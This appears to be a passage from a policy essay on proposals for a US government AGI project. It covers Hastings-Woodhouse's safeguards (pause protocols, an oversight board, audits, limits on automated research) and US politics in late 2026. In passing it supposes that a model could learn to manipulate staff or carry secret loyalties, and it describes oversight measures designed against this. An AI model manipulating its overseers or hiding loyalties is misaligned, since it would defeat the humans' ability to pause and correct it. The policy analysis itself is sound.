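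Several labs under strict public rules therefore look safer than one project, as long as none of them gets far ahead. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, barring systems in both companies and government from helping with coups, and giving more than one independent institution access to the most powerful systems. These measures would be worth having with either one project or several labs.

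### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous if the government creates one, and takes no position on whether it should. She says she has four priorities but names only three: to find out how hard alignment is, to keep the option of abandoning the race, and to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features, most of which respond to an objection critics have made to The Project.

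| Safety feature | What it would involve | Objection it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute and whenever a model shows a listed ability | Secrecy would hide failures |
| Pause protocols | Limits set in advance, and a way for technical staff to stop a training run | Nobody would spend the lead on safety |
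| Board oversight | Civilian experts whom Congress empowers to block risky steps | Officials couldn't judge technical risks |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to check safety practices and another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Managers would play down their own project's risks |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams who track rivals and plan for crises | The country might race a rival that was far behind |
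| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a treaty | No agreement could hold |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they may speed up research | People would lose track of the work |

The pause protocol is the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the person who called the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up. Toyota factory workers can stop the production line in a similar way. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt training, but expects the approval requirement to limit the damage.

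Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have more power than the scientists who advised on the atomic bomb. In 1945 a committee on nuclear policy had a panel of four physicists, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. She prefers to model appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas hers could forbid The Project to train a larger model or to use a new one for research.

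The technical teams would have to show the board that each major step was safe before taking it, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make an argument of that quality for an AI system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would effectively delay AGI until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs.

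Aschenbrenner's Project seems unlikely to follow those rules. He wants it to build AGI fast, and he expects its leaders to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Under the proposed system, work would stop if the data were ambiguous, because the teams would have failed to make their case. If the project obeyed the board, the result would be much like the pause that many critics want. But Congress would have created the project to beat China, and might well change the law once the board began to slow it down.

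The limit on automated research has a similar drawback. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. She therefore proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. That would be sensible for a project with no close rival, but very difficult to maintain during the race Aschenbrenner describes.

The safeguards do least to address the concentration of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves mostly outside her report. She limits the board to questions of technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful, and says the project should plan for an "internal coup" by some of its members. The response could be an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a group of engineers, but not against the president, who commands the military.

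### Washington in late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, as officials began to feel what was happening and asked whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. By autumn 2026, the mood had changed at the largest labs but not in the White House. Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press.

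Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, having met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). With an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, the force looks like the first stage of what Aschenbrenner described.

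The task force's work looks much less like Aschenbrenner's government project than its name does, and the name is only Trump's usual term for AI. The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, as heading it alongside Clayton. A body that was about to merge the labs and move their researchers to a secure site would be unlikely to start by consulting religious organisations.

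In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that most resembles The Project on paper. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is meant to help scientists use AI with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, and it leaves the AI companies in charge of their own models. Congress has not created the AGI programme that a commission recommended in 2024.

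Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This is weaker evidence against The Project than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner also thought regulation was the wrong tool, and a president could reject safety rules for companies and still want to command their best systems. But someone who expected AI to decide the next war would probably not describe the problem as a few bad elements.

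The labs' request for antitrust relief is also evidence against The Project. Anthropic's chief executive wanted only permission to discuss safety with competitors, which is far less than a merger, but even this was controversial. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

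Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Democratic control probably makes The Project less likely in the short term, because Democrats would have to appropriate trillions of dollars for a programme under a president they oppose. If they did agree, they would have a strong reason to insist on real oversight, and under Aschenbrenner's proposal for Senate confirmation, the key officials would need approval from a Senate that the president's party didn't control.

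The government's task force, voluntary accord with the companies and science programme do not amount to The Project. The leading labs are still separate companies, private investors pay for most of their data centres, and their chief executives decide what to train. Aschenbrenner can fairly say that his forecast window runs to 2028 and that he expected Washington to act late and suddenly.

The government could act quickly under the Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse notes lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. A president might use it to direct most of the country's AI chips to a single project, leaving everyone else without enough to train a leading model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it does, a frightened president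 could begin The Project before Congress had passed any of the safeguards.
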